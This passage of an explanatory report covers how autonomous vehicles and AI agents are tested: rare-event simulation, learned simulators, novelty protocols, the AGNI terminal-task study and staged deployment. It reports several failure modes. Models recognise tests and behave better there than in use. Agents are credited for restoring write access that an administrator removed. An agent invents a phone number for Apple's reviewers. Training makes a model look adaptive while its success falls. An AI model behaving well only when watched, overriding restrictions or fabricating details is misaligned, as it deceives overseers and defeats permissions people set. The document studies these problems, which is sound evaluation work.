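This works so well only because the testers already knew what causes the crash. Suppose a low sun also causes one crash in a million runs, and the testers did not alter how often the simulator produces one. The true rate is then two in a million. But 300 runs will almost certainly include no crash of the second kind, so the testers will still report one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. If the altered simulator never produces a low sun, more runs will not correct the mistake. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states the general condition that $Q(x)$ must be above zero for every scenario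 in which a failure is possible.

Real traffic has far more than two variables, and importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of variables grows, as Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) note in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They therefore let most of the simulated vehicles behave as in recorded traffic and alter only a few manoeuvres at critical moments. This suits road accidents, which mostly involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of road deaths occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

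Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to choose these manoeuvres (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Nearly all moments in traffic are uneventful and give such a network nothing to learn from, so they discarded more than 99% of them and trained it on the rest. They then estimated how often a simulated driving system would crash on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway. Direct sampling needed 190 million drives to reach the chosen precision of about 30%. In traffic altered by the network, 91,000 drives were enough, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed about three times in a thousand drives in the altered traffic and fewer than two times in ten million in ordinary traffic, but the two estimates agreed after weighting.

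O'Kelly and colleagues had achieved a much smaller gain, finding between two and twenty times as many dangerous events as direct sampling, perhaps partly because they altered about 500 variables at once. They also caution that an estimate of this kind is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found a crash much like the one in the worked example. Another vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a complete stop. The other vehicle drove off, but the Autoware car accelerated very slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The testers had programmed sharp cut-ins and inattentive following drivers separately, and the simulator combined them. Quicker acceleration after the cut-in might have prevented the collision.

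Sun and colleagues also estimated that Autoware's planning software would crash about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test gave the software perfect information about the traffic around it, so the estimate excludes crashes that camera or detector errors would have caused.

### Conditions the simulator does not contain

The main objection to all these methods is that a search can vary only what the simulator contains. Suppose the outcome of a real drive depends on $x$, which the simulator varies, and on $u$, which it keeps fixed at $u_0$. Even the best possible search will find only the values of $x$ for which the car fails when $u=u_0$. It will miss any failure that occurs only when $u$ is different, for example when a police officer directs traffic by hand.

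This is true of the best studies too. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scenario: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the physical environment and digital information. Their 2023 study deals mainly with road geometry and moving objects. The speed-up of 2,100 times therefore applies to crashes caused by traffic and does not help show what the car would do in a flood. The search results also cannot be used in the Good–Turing formula to estimate the unseen mass, because the simulated runs are not a sample of what the cars will meet.

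Real recordings can reveal factors that a model has left out. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, study a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Experts first list conditions that might make the detector miss an object, such as another vehicle blocking its view. The researchers use real drives to estimate how likely a miss is under each combination of these conditions, then look for scenes with too many surprising results. If surprising results should occur 5% of the time, a scene with 40 vehicles should contain about two. If it contains eight, something not on the list may be affecting the detector. The experts examine the scene, suggest a cause, such as dense traffic, and check whether adding it to the model makes surprising results less common.

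The method detects the gap without anyone first naming the missing factor. But it needs a recording in which the factor occurs, and people still have to recognise the factor.

### Worlds generated from video

Learned simulators partly answer the objection, because they can depict things no engineer programmed. Waymo introduced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It generates the camera and lidar data a car would record during a drive, and the scene responds to what the car does. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

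According to Waymo, most companies train such simulators only on their own recordings, so the simulators learn only about what the companies' fleets have encountered. Waymo instead started from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Those videos presumably included elephants and floods, but ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to also generate the three-dimensional measurements that Waymo's lidar would make.

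Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for example to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation for Waymo's sensors, which the company considers the most realistic option because it starts from real footage.

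A text description does not give the probability of the scene it describes, though. Engineers can use a generated tornado to find out whether the car fails in one, but they cannot calculate its weight $P(x)/Q(x)$ without knowing how often cars encounter tornadoes. Generated worlds are therefore better suited to falsification than to estimating failure rates.

### Whether simulated failures match the road

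A failure in a generated world is useful to developers only if the real car would fail in the same way, and there is little public evidence on whether it would. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

The transfer from video to lidar probably works better for some scenes than for others. An elephant is large and solid, so a model that has learned its shape from video can predict fairly well where laser pulses would hit it. Floodwater can reflect the pulses away from the sensor, and spray can return them early, so a video of a flood shows much less about what the lidar would measure. If the generated measurements are too clean, the simulated car will perform better than a real one.

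Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that video-based simulators often had trouble with realistic behaviour and physics, and that the errors grew as a simulation ran. Waymo says a more efficient version of its model can now run longer scenes that stay realistic.

The evidence is somewhat better for simulators that generate only traffic movements. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a 2023 paper, reports a learned simulator that reproduces how often real drivers crash, in what ways and how severely. It also warns that people may drive differently around an autonomous car. A simulator can also match the overall crash rate of human drivers without reproducing the particular mistakes of one company's software. Feng and colleagues came closer to real driving conditions by driving a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. This checks how the car brakes and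 steers, but a model still determines how the surrounding traffic behaves.

A company could use its own incident records to test how closely the simulated car's behavior matches the real car's. It could recreate the conditions that led to 50 real failures, none of them used to build the simulator, and count how often the simulated car makes the same mistake. It should also recreate 50 difficult situations that the real car handled well, since a simulator in which the car always fails would reproduce all the failures. Waymo has suitable cases, including the closed freeway ramps that its cars entered in Phoenix and the flooded lanes that led to a recall. The published examples show that its simulator can depict a flood, but not whether it would have exposed the fault behind the recall.

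### Shared blind spots

A simulator can also be wrong about the same things as the car. If both learned from the same recordings, in which police officers hardly ever direct traffic, the car may misread hand signals and the simulator may generate officers who just stand at the roadside. The car then drives past them correctly in every run.

Suppose a car would mishandle 100 kinds of unusual condition. If the simulator has an 80% chance of depicting each kind accurately, a thorough search can expose about 80 of them. But suppose the car mishandles 70 of the 100 because the company's recordings don't include them, and the simulator, which was trained on the same recordings, depicts only a tenth of those 70 accurately. The search then exposes about 7 of the 70 and 24 of the other 30. After the developers fix all 31, the car passes every simulated test but would still mishandle 69 kinds of condition.

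Starting from general video should reduce this overlap, because the videos used to train Genie 3 show many things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. The overlap may remain in the lidar measurements, since Waymo presumably used its own recordings to teach the model to produce them. It may also grow if Waymo trains the car in the same simulator that it uses for testing. Training in varied simulations can make a policy more robust, as domain randomisation does, but the car may also learn to rely on the simulator's errors, and tests in that simulator would not reveal this reliance. Testing in a second simulator, built by other people from other data, would expose some of these errors, though two simulators that both learned from public video could still share some.

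## Testing with changes hidden from the builders

A second simulator helps because its builders made different guesses about the world. Testers who invent changes to a task can help in the same way, provided the system's builders do not learn of the changes in advance. If a team knows that its delivery robot will be tested on slippery pavement, it can add slippery pavement to the training simulator, and passing the test then shows only that the robot can handle that condition.

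Scheirer recommends a "firewall" between the people who create novelties and the people who build systems to detect them. He argues that evaluations in AI generally leak information to the builders, and that novelty tests are especially sensitive to leaks because the number of possible novelties has no limit. If builders learn that the next change will affect gravity, they have far fewer possibilities to prepare for. Testers can't keep everything secret, though. Scheirer wants them to describe everything that counts as known, because otherwise nobody can tell which novelties matter, and to supply practice novelties that do not occur in the real test.

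### The SAIL-ON protocol

SAIL-ON's evaluators used a standard kind of trial. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out a general version:

1. The agent trains only on familiar tasks.
2. In each trial it first gets a series of familiar tasks, and it does not know how many.
3. The testers then introduce a change, which stays in place until the end of the trial.
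4. After every task, the testers record the agent's score and how probable the agent thinks it is that a change has occurred.
5. The testers reset the agent before the next trial, so it can't carry over what it has learned.

Ordinary measures of accuracy can mislead here. Suppose a trial has five familiar tasks and 40 changed ones, and an agent reports a change from the very first task. It is right about 40 tasks out of 45, an accuracy of 89%, although it has detected nothing. Pinto and colleagues therefore count a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. If $F_t$ is the number of false alarms in trial $t$ and $H_t$ the number of correct ones, the detection rate over a set of trials $T$ is

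$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf 1\{F_t=0\ \text{and}\ H_t>0\}$$

A second measure, the detection delay, is the average number of changed tasks the agent needs before it raises the alarm in those trials.

An agent can still exploit what its builders know about the test. Each trial in one set described below had between one and 40 familiar tasks, followed by 40 changed ones. An agent whose builder knew this could raise the alarm at task 41 every time, ignoring the tasks themselves, and its detection rate would be 100%. Only its delay in detecting the change would reveal this, averaging 20.5 tasks if all lengths of the familiar stretch were equally common.

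Testers measure recovered performance by the success rate on all the changed tasks and by the success rate on the last few. An agent that fails the first ten of 40 changed tasks and passes the rest gets 75% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so comparing the two rates shows how long it took to adapt. Pinto and colleagues point out that some changes make a task easier or harder for every agent. An agent that has adapted perfectly to a harder task may still score lower than it did before the change.

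The protocol has an uninformed version, in which the agent has to notice the change by itself, and an informed version, in which the testers tell it when the change arrives. The informed version therefore measures only adaptation.

### People and game-playing agents

Gamage and colleagues ran both versions in a clone of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They took one change from each level of SAIL-ON's list and paired each one with each of five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 combinations. They also recruited 47 people, none of them experienced players.

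The people correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, after an average of 1.07 changed tasks. Datalab, a program with hand-written strategies, was the best agent in the uninformed version, but it correctly detected the change in only 45% of trials and took about eight tasks. The people had an advantage, however, because they saw at most four familiar tasks per trial, which gave them few chances to raise a false alarm, and because they had to say after every task whether they had noticed anything new.

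The next table gives success rates after a period of adjustment, measured on the last two of four changed tasks for the people and the last 20 of 40 for the agents. The agents ran in the informed version. All three are based on the same neural network, trained by reinforcement learning.

| Change | People | Network that stays fixed | Network that keeps training | Network with an added adaptation method |
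|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Some wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity reverses | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Average of all eight changes | 84% | 15% | 19% | 44% |

The zeros occurred because the agents aimed with the game's trajectory planner, which assumed ordinary gravity and a slingshot on the left. The agents could learn to choose different targets, but they couldn't change the planner. Moving the slingshot was the easiest change for people but made the task impossible for these agents, so a single difficulty ranking for both would have been misleading.

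The adaptation method slightly outperformed people on the magnetic objects, but only with ten times as many attempts. After four tasks, it had not reached the human level. These are small agents from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do in the game.

People did not always need to detect a change to adapt to it. When the upward push of some turbulent air became stronger, some people did not notice, but they aimed slightly differently and did just as well as those who had noticed. An agent in these trials can also detect a change without knowing what caused it, because Gamage and colleagues chose tasks where the old solution always stops working, so the agent only has to observe that it has started to fail.

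### Breaking the assumption behind a successful run

The designers of a game know how players can solve each level, but a language-model agent that types commands into a computer terminal can often do a job in dozens of ways, and a change that blocks one may not affect the others. *When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, addresses this problem with a program called AGNI, which first examines how an agent succeeds and then removes something that the success depended on.

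They describe a task as an instruction $I$, an environment $E$ and a grader $G$ that checks the result. AGNI changes only the environment:

$$(I,E,G)\;\longrightarrow\;(I,E',G)$$

For example, an agent might write its results to a directory called /workspace. Its method depends on the directory being writable, which the instruction doesn't state. AGNI makes the directory read-only. The agent could still succeed by restoring its write permission, and the grader accepts any method that does the original job.

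AGNI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every part of the process:

1. The model attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if all eight attempts fail.
2. The model reads the attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. These can concern what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds.
3. For each relevant type of assumption, it proposes five changes. AGNI removes duplicates and unsuitable proposals.
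4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution. The new solution must pass the grader and the old reference solution must fail.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must show that the agent responded to the change, and no attempt may involve cheating.

The researchers made 140 pairs of familiar and changed tasks from the Endless Terminals collection and tested seven models five times on each task. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

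| Model | Familiar version | Changed version | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

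The adaptation gap is the success rate on the familiar version minus the success rate on the changed one. A buyer who looked only at the familiar tasks would choose GPT-5.4-mini over DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though GPT-5.4-mini did 12 points worse on the changed tasks. Average success also fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second collection of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third.

The changes came from GPT-5.5's runs, but they also affected the other models. At least 90% of each model's runs involved the changed component, and very few runs succeeded without touching it. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because AGNI kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once.

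OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then, according to the dates in ARC Prize's *Results*. The percentages in the table therefore describe mid-2026 agents, and the best current agents may well have smaller gaps.

### Noticing a change and working out its cause

In a third version of each task, the instruction included an extra sentence that described the change but not how to deal with it. On average, this recovered 71.7% of the gap. A model that lost 30 points would regain about 21.5, so most of that loss would come from not knowing what had changed. The rest of the gap remains, perhaps because some of the changed tasks are harder for anyone.

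GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of its runs, and Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a method that worked in 77.5%. For Grok-4.20, these figures were 55.3% and 47.1%. In about 41% of its runs, Grok-4.20 also repeated a method that had already failed, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.5.

In one task, agents had to count the lines in log files where words such as "ERROR" appeared. AGNI had stored the logs in a different text encoding, which put an invisible zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated its count of zero as suspect, inspected the bytes and read the files correctly. In one of its runs, the usually stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and then reported that the words were absent.

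These results seem to conflict with SAIL-ON's, where agents that could characterise a novelty did not adapt significantly better. In the terminal tasks, every model succeeded more often when it had identified the cause before changing its method. Grok-4.20 succeeded 64% of the time with a diagnosis and 20% without. The domains could explain the difference, since a player can correct its aim without knowing why the bird fell short, while an agent that doesn't know which setting is wrong has thousands to choose from. But the evidence is only a correlation, and some changes may be both easy to diagnose and easy to fix. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each run included a diagnosis, even for its own runs, and it knew which runs had succeeded. The researchers told it not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but knowing the outcome may still have affected its judgment.

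More reasoning effort helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% with low effort to 61.9% with high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best with medium effort.

### Training on changed tasks

The researchers also used AGNI to produce training tasks, and trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The test tasks were different from the training tasks.

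| Training | Success on familiar tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 familiar tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| The same 8,000, with practice at predicting what the terminal will print | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| 4,000 familiar tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

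Ordinary training made the model much better at familiar tasks but widened the gap from 29 to 46 points. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and barely lowered it on familiar ones. In the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

The model in the third row never trained on a changed task, yet it did nearly as well on changed tasks as a model that had trained on 4,000 of them. This result deserves more attention than the researchers give it. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model recognise wrong output, although the experiment does not test this explanation.

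Rewarding the model for looking adaptive was less successful. One reward gave the model credit for trying new fixes after a failure it had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The model then applied those labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but 41% of its commands failed, up from 17%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so part of the improvement could come from learning what its changes tend to look like. On changed tasks from another collection, the gain was much smaller, from 2.7% to 5.0%, but AGNI made those changes too. A fairer test would use changes written by another team.

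### Wrong answers that look right

Other tests for agents start from a prepared list of disturbances. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the software tools that an agent calls fail in four ways. Each failure was either open, such as an error message, or silent, such as a correctly formatted but negative stock count, and it either affected only the first call or was permanent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when none of the tools failed.

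| Failure | Success with the standard prompt | Success after a warning that tools may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open, first call only | 49% | 76% |
| Open, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Silent, first call only | 6% | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% |

An error message prompts the agent to do something else, while a wrong value gets used in the next step. The warning did not identify the faulty tool, so it gave the agent much less information than AGNI's disclosed versions did, but it still raised success on silent failures more than fourfold. Zhu and colleagues found that as model size increased, the ability to recover improved 3.66 times more slowly than the ability to do the basic tasks.

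In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on professional and office software tasks. They removed, added or falsified information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedure, the record of earlier work or the description of a tool. This makes 12 kinds of disturbance. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their original score on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most generally capable of them, lost 5.7% and 12.6%.

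More capable models tended to lose less, but the relation was weak and could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, yet on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Each set had only 25 original tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the small sample. Xu and colleagues examined one model more closely and found that a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. With a false description, as with the silent failures, the agent got no error message.

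Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept every type of variation in their test out of the training data. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one to imitate examples and one by reinforcement learning, and then renamed tools, changed what they did or made them return nothing. Both copies got worse. The copy trained on examples relied on the tools' familiar names. The copy trained by reinforcement learning was better at interpreting the tools' descriptions, but was bad at recognising tasks that had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward given only for reaching an answer.

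### Newly invented games

Testers can go further and invent the whole task. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI on games whose rules, objects or goals are hidden from the player at first. A new level of a familiar game would not qualify. Ordinary people must also be able to learn the games, which gives a human baseline and keeps the designers from inventing rules so arbitrary that failure would mean little.

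ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a test of this kind. It consists of 135 turn-based grid games that come without instructions. In one, the player can slide tiles sideways and has to discover that the aim is to line up cells of a certain colour. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

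The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that two leading models that spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

Current models also learn the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its score depended heavily on the software around it. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, but it reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Two companies that use the same model could therefore get agents with very different abilities to adapt.

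Astra's scores on new games don't show that the gap in the terminal tasks has closed too. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the rules are unknown, as in an informed trial, so it has reason to explore. An agent in one of AGNI's tasks starts with a method that has nearly always worked and has to discover that it no longer does. Astra may be good at this as well. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and involve no chance, unlike much of the real world.

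### What the evaluators did not imagine

Hiding a change from the builders does not help if the testers share their blind spots. AGNI does not fully separate the two roles, because GPT-5.5 produced the runs, listed their assumptions, invented the changes and judged the results, and was also one of the models tested. AGNI will never break an assumption that GPT-5.5 relies on but fails to list. GPT-5.5 also rated how realistic the changes were, and judged 72% of them plausible.

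Two teams that work separately can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 50 kinds of change that defeat an agent, the second finds 40, and ten are on both lists. The second team has then found a fifth of the first team's changes. If it has found a fifth of all such changes, the total is

$$\frac{50\times40}{10}=200$$

The two lists together contain 80 changes, so about 120 are on neither. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. If they have read the same papers and have 30 changes in common, the estimated total falls to about 67, with only about seven missing from both lists. Shared blind spots therefore make both the test and the estimate look better than they are. Teams with different backgrounds, such as network engineers and people who use the agent every day, would give a more trustworthy figure.

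These tests, like a simulated search for failures, do not measure how often an agent will fail in use, because the testers put a change into every task. If 2% of a company's tasks involved changes like AGNI's, GPT-5.5's overall success rate would be about 96.6%, less than half a percentage point below its rate on familiar tasks. The company would need its own records to know whether 2% is realistic.

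### Changes that have no good solution

AGNI and NovPhy both require every changed task to be solvable. This makes sense for measuring adaptation, since no agent can adapt to an impossible task, but it leaves out cases where an agent should stop or ask for help. For example, a company's agents might meet 100 changes, of which 60 have a good solution and 40 do not. Tests limited to solvable tasks would not measure how the agents handle those 40.

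| | Solves the solvable cases | Stops in the others | Right response in all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that never gives up | 80% | 0% | 48 |
| Agent that stops when in doubt | 65% | 90% | 75 |

A test that contained only solvable changes would rank the first agent higher. Some other tests correct for this. Lv and colleagues measure how often an agent refuses an impossible task, and Zhu and colleagues count stopping as success when a tool has failed permanently and has no alternative.

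An administrator may have made the directory read-only by mistake, or to protect its contents. An agent that restores its own write access passes AGNI's test in both cases. AGNI rejects runs that violate the task's explicit requirements, but the instruction does not mention the directory's permissions. Training on such tasks could therefore teach an agent to treat restrictions as obstacles. Testers could include pairs of tasks in which the same restriction is accidental in one and deliberate in the other, with evidence of the reason in a file the agent can read. An agent would pass only if it removed the accidental restriction and respected the deliberate one.

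### How a hidden test wears out

A change is hidden only until someone publishes it or trains a model on it. Ying and colleagues call the novelty of a game "ephemeral", because players soon become familiar with how it works. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that players had completed more than a million games of ARC-AGI-3 by May 2026, and that the organisers keep each AI run with the model's reasoning. If records of the public games enter a training set, later models will have seen games of this type. Scores from the non-public games are better evidence, but those games have the same format as the public ones.

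Suppose an agent can adapt to half of all new changes, but 40 of the 100 changes in a test are now in its training data. If it passes all 40 and half of the other 60, it scores 70%. Testers who believe the changes are still secret will overestimate its ability to adapt by 20 percentage points.

Ying and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark as a process that keeps generating new games. Memorising individual games then doesn't help, but a model may still learn the generator's patterns, as Qwen3-8B may have done with AGNI's. Testers can check for this by keeping a second generator, written by other people, that no developer has used for training. If an agent does well on new changes from the first generator and much worse on equally hard ones from the second, it has mostly learned the first generator's patterns. The second generator will also stop being a useful check once developers train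 on its output.

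## From test results to deployment

After all its tests, a company still has to decide whether to release the system. The argument for release usually runs as follows:

1. The system failed in at most 1% of the tests.
2. The tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.
3. The system behaves the same way in a test as in use.
4. Neither the system nor the conditions change after the tests.
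5. Therefore the system will fail in at most about 1% of cases in use.

The first premise is a matter of statistics. When the second is false, the usual reason is distribution shift or novelty. Releasing the system can itself make the fourth false. For example, programmers who see a coding agent do well at small jobs start giving it large ones that nobody tested it on.

The third premise, that a system behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, holds for a car's brakes but can fail for other systems. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. Engineers had to program that deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

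### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. When researchers showed leading models records of past sessions and asked which came from evaluations, the models did much better than chance. In other experiments, researchers weakened the internal signals that a model produces when it seems to recognise a test, and some models then misbehaved more. Tests often contain obvious clues, such as an invented company name or an incriminating email that the agent finds within minutes.

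A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, and $m$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does not think it is in a test. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, the testers will measure

$$r_{\text{test}}=(1-a)\,m$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 10%, provided that it never mistakes real use for a test. Tests can also overstate the rate. A model may treat an obviously staged blackmail plot as fiction and play along, although it would refuse in a real office.

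Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real usage. They take past conversations that they have permission to use, remove personal details, cut each one off before the old model's last answer and let the new model answer instead. The test then includes real users' typing errors and half-explained problems. This works less well for agents. A new agent may run a command that the old one never ran, so developers have to simulate the result, and a clumsy simulation is a clue that the agent is being tested. Replayed conversations also cover only what people used the previous model for.

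### Long tasks in the real world

Testers can also let an agent work in the real world and watch it closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give a loose definition of such tests in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An open-world evaluation typically consists of one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. The setting is real, people may help the agent past obstacles, and the testers read the records of its work instead of relying on an average score.

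In their first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were mainly interested in the other steps, which included signing the app, putting a privacy policy on a web page, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where to find the correct login details, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

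The whole job cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking the app's status.

A coding benchmark would have ended when the app ran, so it would have missed the cost of waiting for Apple. It would probably have missed the phone number too, because a simulated form can check only that it has the right number of digits, whereas a real reviewer might call it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, for instance when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could otherwise do the task.

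One success shows that an agent can do a task, but gives little indication of how reliably it can do it. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that succeeds in its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are unstandardised and hard to reproduce, and recommend them mainly as early warnings. They told Apple about the result a month before publishing it, because people could soon use agents to submit thousands of spam apps. A business that wants to know how often an agent will invent a phone number needs many more attempts, and deploying the agent may be the only way to get them.

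### Extending use in stages

Before a new system controls anything, a company can run it alongside the existing one. Both get the same inputs, but only the existing system's decisions take effect, and engineers study the cases where the two disagree. In a car, a human driver can take the place of the existing system.

Silent running could reveal unforeseen problems, such as a Waymo car's attempt to overtake a freeway roadblock. California police sometimes zigzag across all the lanes with their lights on to slow traffic before a hazard. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused the first time he saw this, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. If Waymo's software had been running silently in his car, its plan to overtake would have clearly differed from what he did, even if nobody had thought to test for roadblocks.

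A silent system's choices do not affect what happens next, though. Hogan's car would have stayed behind the police whatever the software planned, so engineers could not have learned what the software would do once the police had blocked the car's way. They would also learn nothing from situations in which the driver and the software made the same mistake.

The next step is a staged release, in which the company first gives the new version to a small part of its fleet or customers. For example, a fleet might have 5,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes one dangerous error in 100,000 trips, and the company needs three days after the first error to diagnose the fault and stop it.

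| | All 5,000 cars get the new version | 50 cars get it first |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day with the new version | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for the first error | 1 day | 100 days |
| Further errors while the company reacts | 3 | 0.03 |

Staging prevents the further errors, but the company still discovers the fault only after one dangerous error, and it has to wait much longer for that error. Few companies would wait 100 days. After ten days without an error among the 50 cars, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. Staged release therefore protects best against common faults and faults that make many cars fail at the same place.

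Engineers who run large online services also cause faults on purpose. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, when staff are available to respond. In more careful versions, engineers choose a measure of health, such as how many films start each second, and predict that it will stay steady. They cause a fault for a small share of users and stop if the measure falls. A robotaxi company could send out 20 empty cars at night and delay every answer they get from remote staff by ten minutes. That would have tested the assumption that only a few cars would wait for help at once, which failed in the San Francisco power cut.

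Fault injection is acceptable only where engineers can limit and undo the damage. For example, they can withhold answers from empty cars, but sending someone posing as a police officer into freeway traffic would be irresponsible.

### Measuring in use, and agreeing changes in advance

Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry in practice presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and treats any defect that appears later as a mistake in development or manufacturing. Under UL 4600, developers instead have to assume that some claims in their safety case will turn out false, and take measurements that will expose them, called safety performance indicators. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. For the claim that a robotaxi stays out of closed lanes, the indicator could be the number of wrong entries per 10,000 closures that the cars pass. If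 the figure exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the design or the safety argument, even if no one was hurt.

Unlike an indicator tied to a narrow claim, a broad indicator can detect a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about, because it measures an effect that many causes share. A company could count how often police contact it about a car, how often passengers press the emergency button, or how often the vehicle behind has to brake hard. Any of these counts might have risen after the first attempt to overtake a roadblock, even though nobody had written a claim about roadblocks.

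Companies respond to such measurements by changing the system, and the changed system is no longer the one that passed the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles this through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, it asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how each will be made and tested, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

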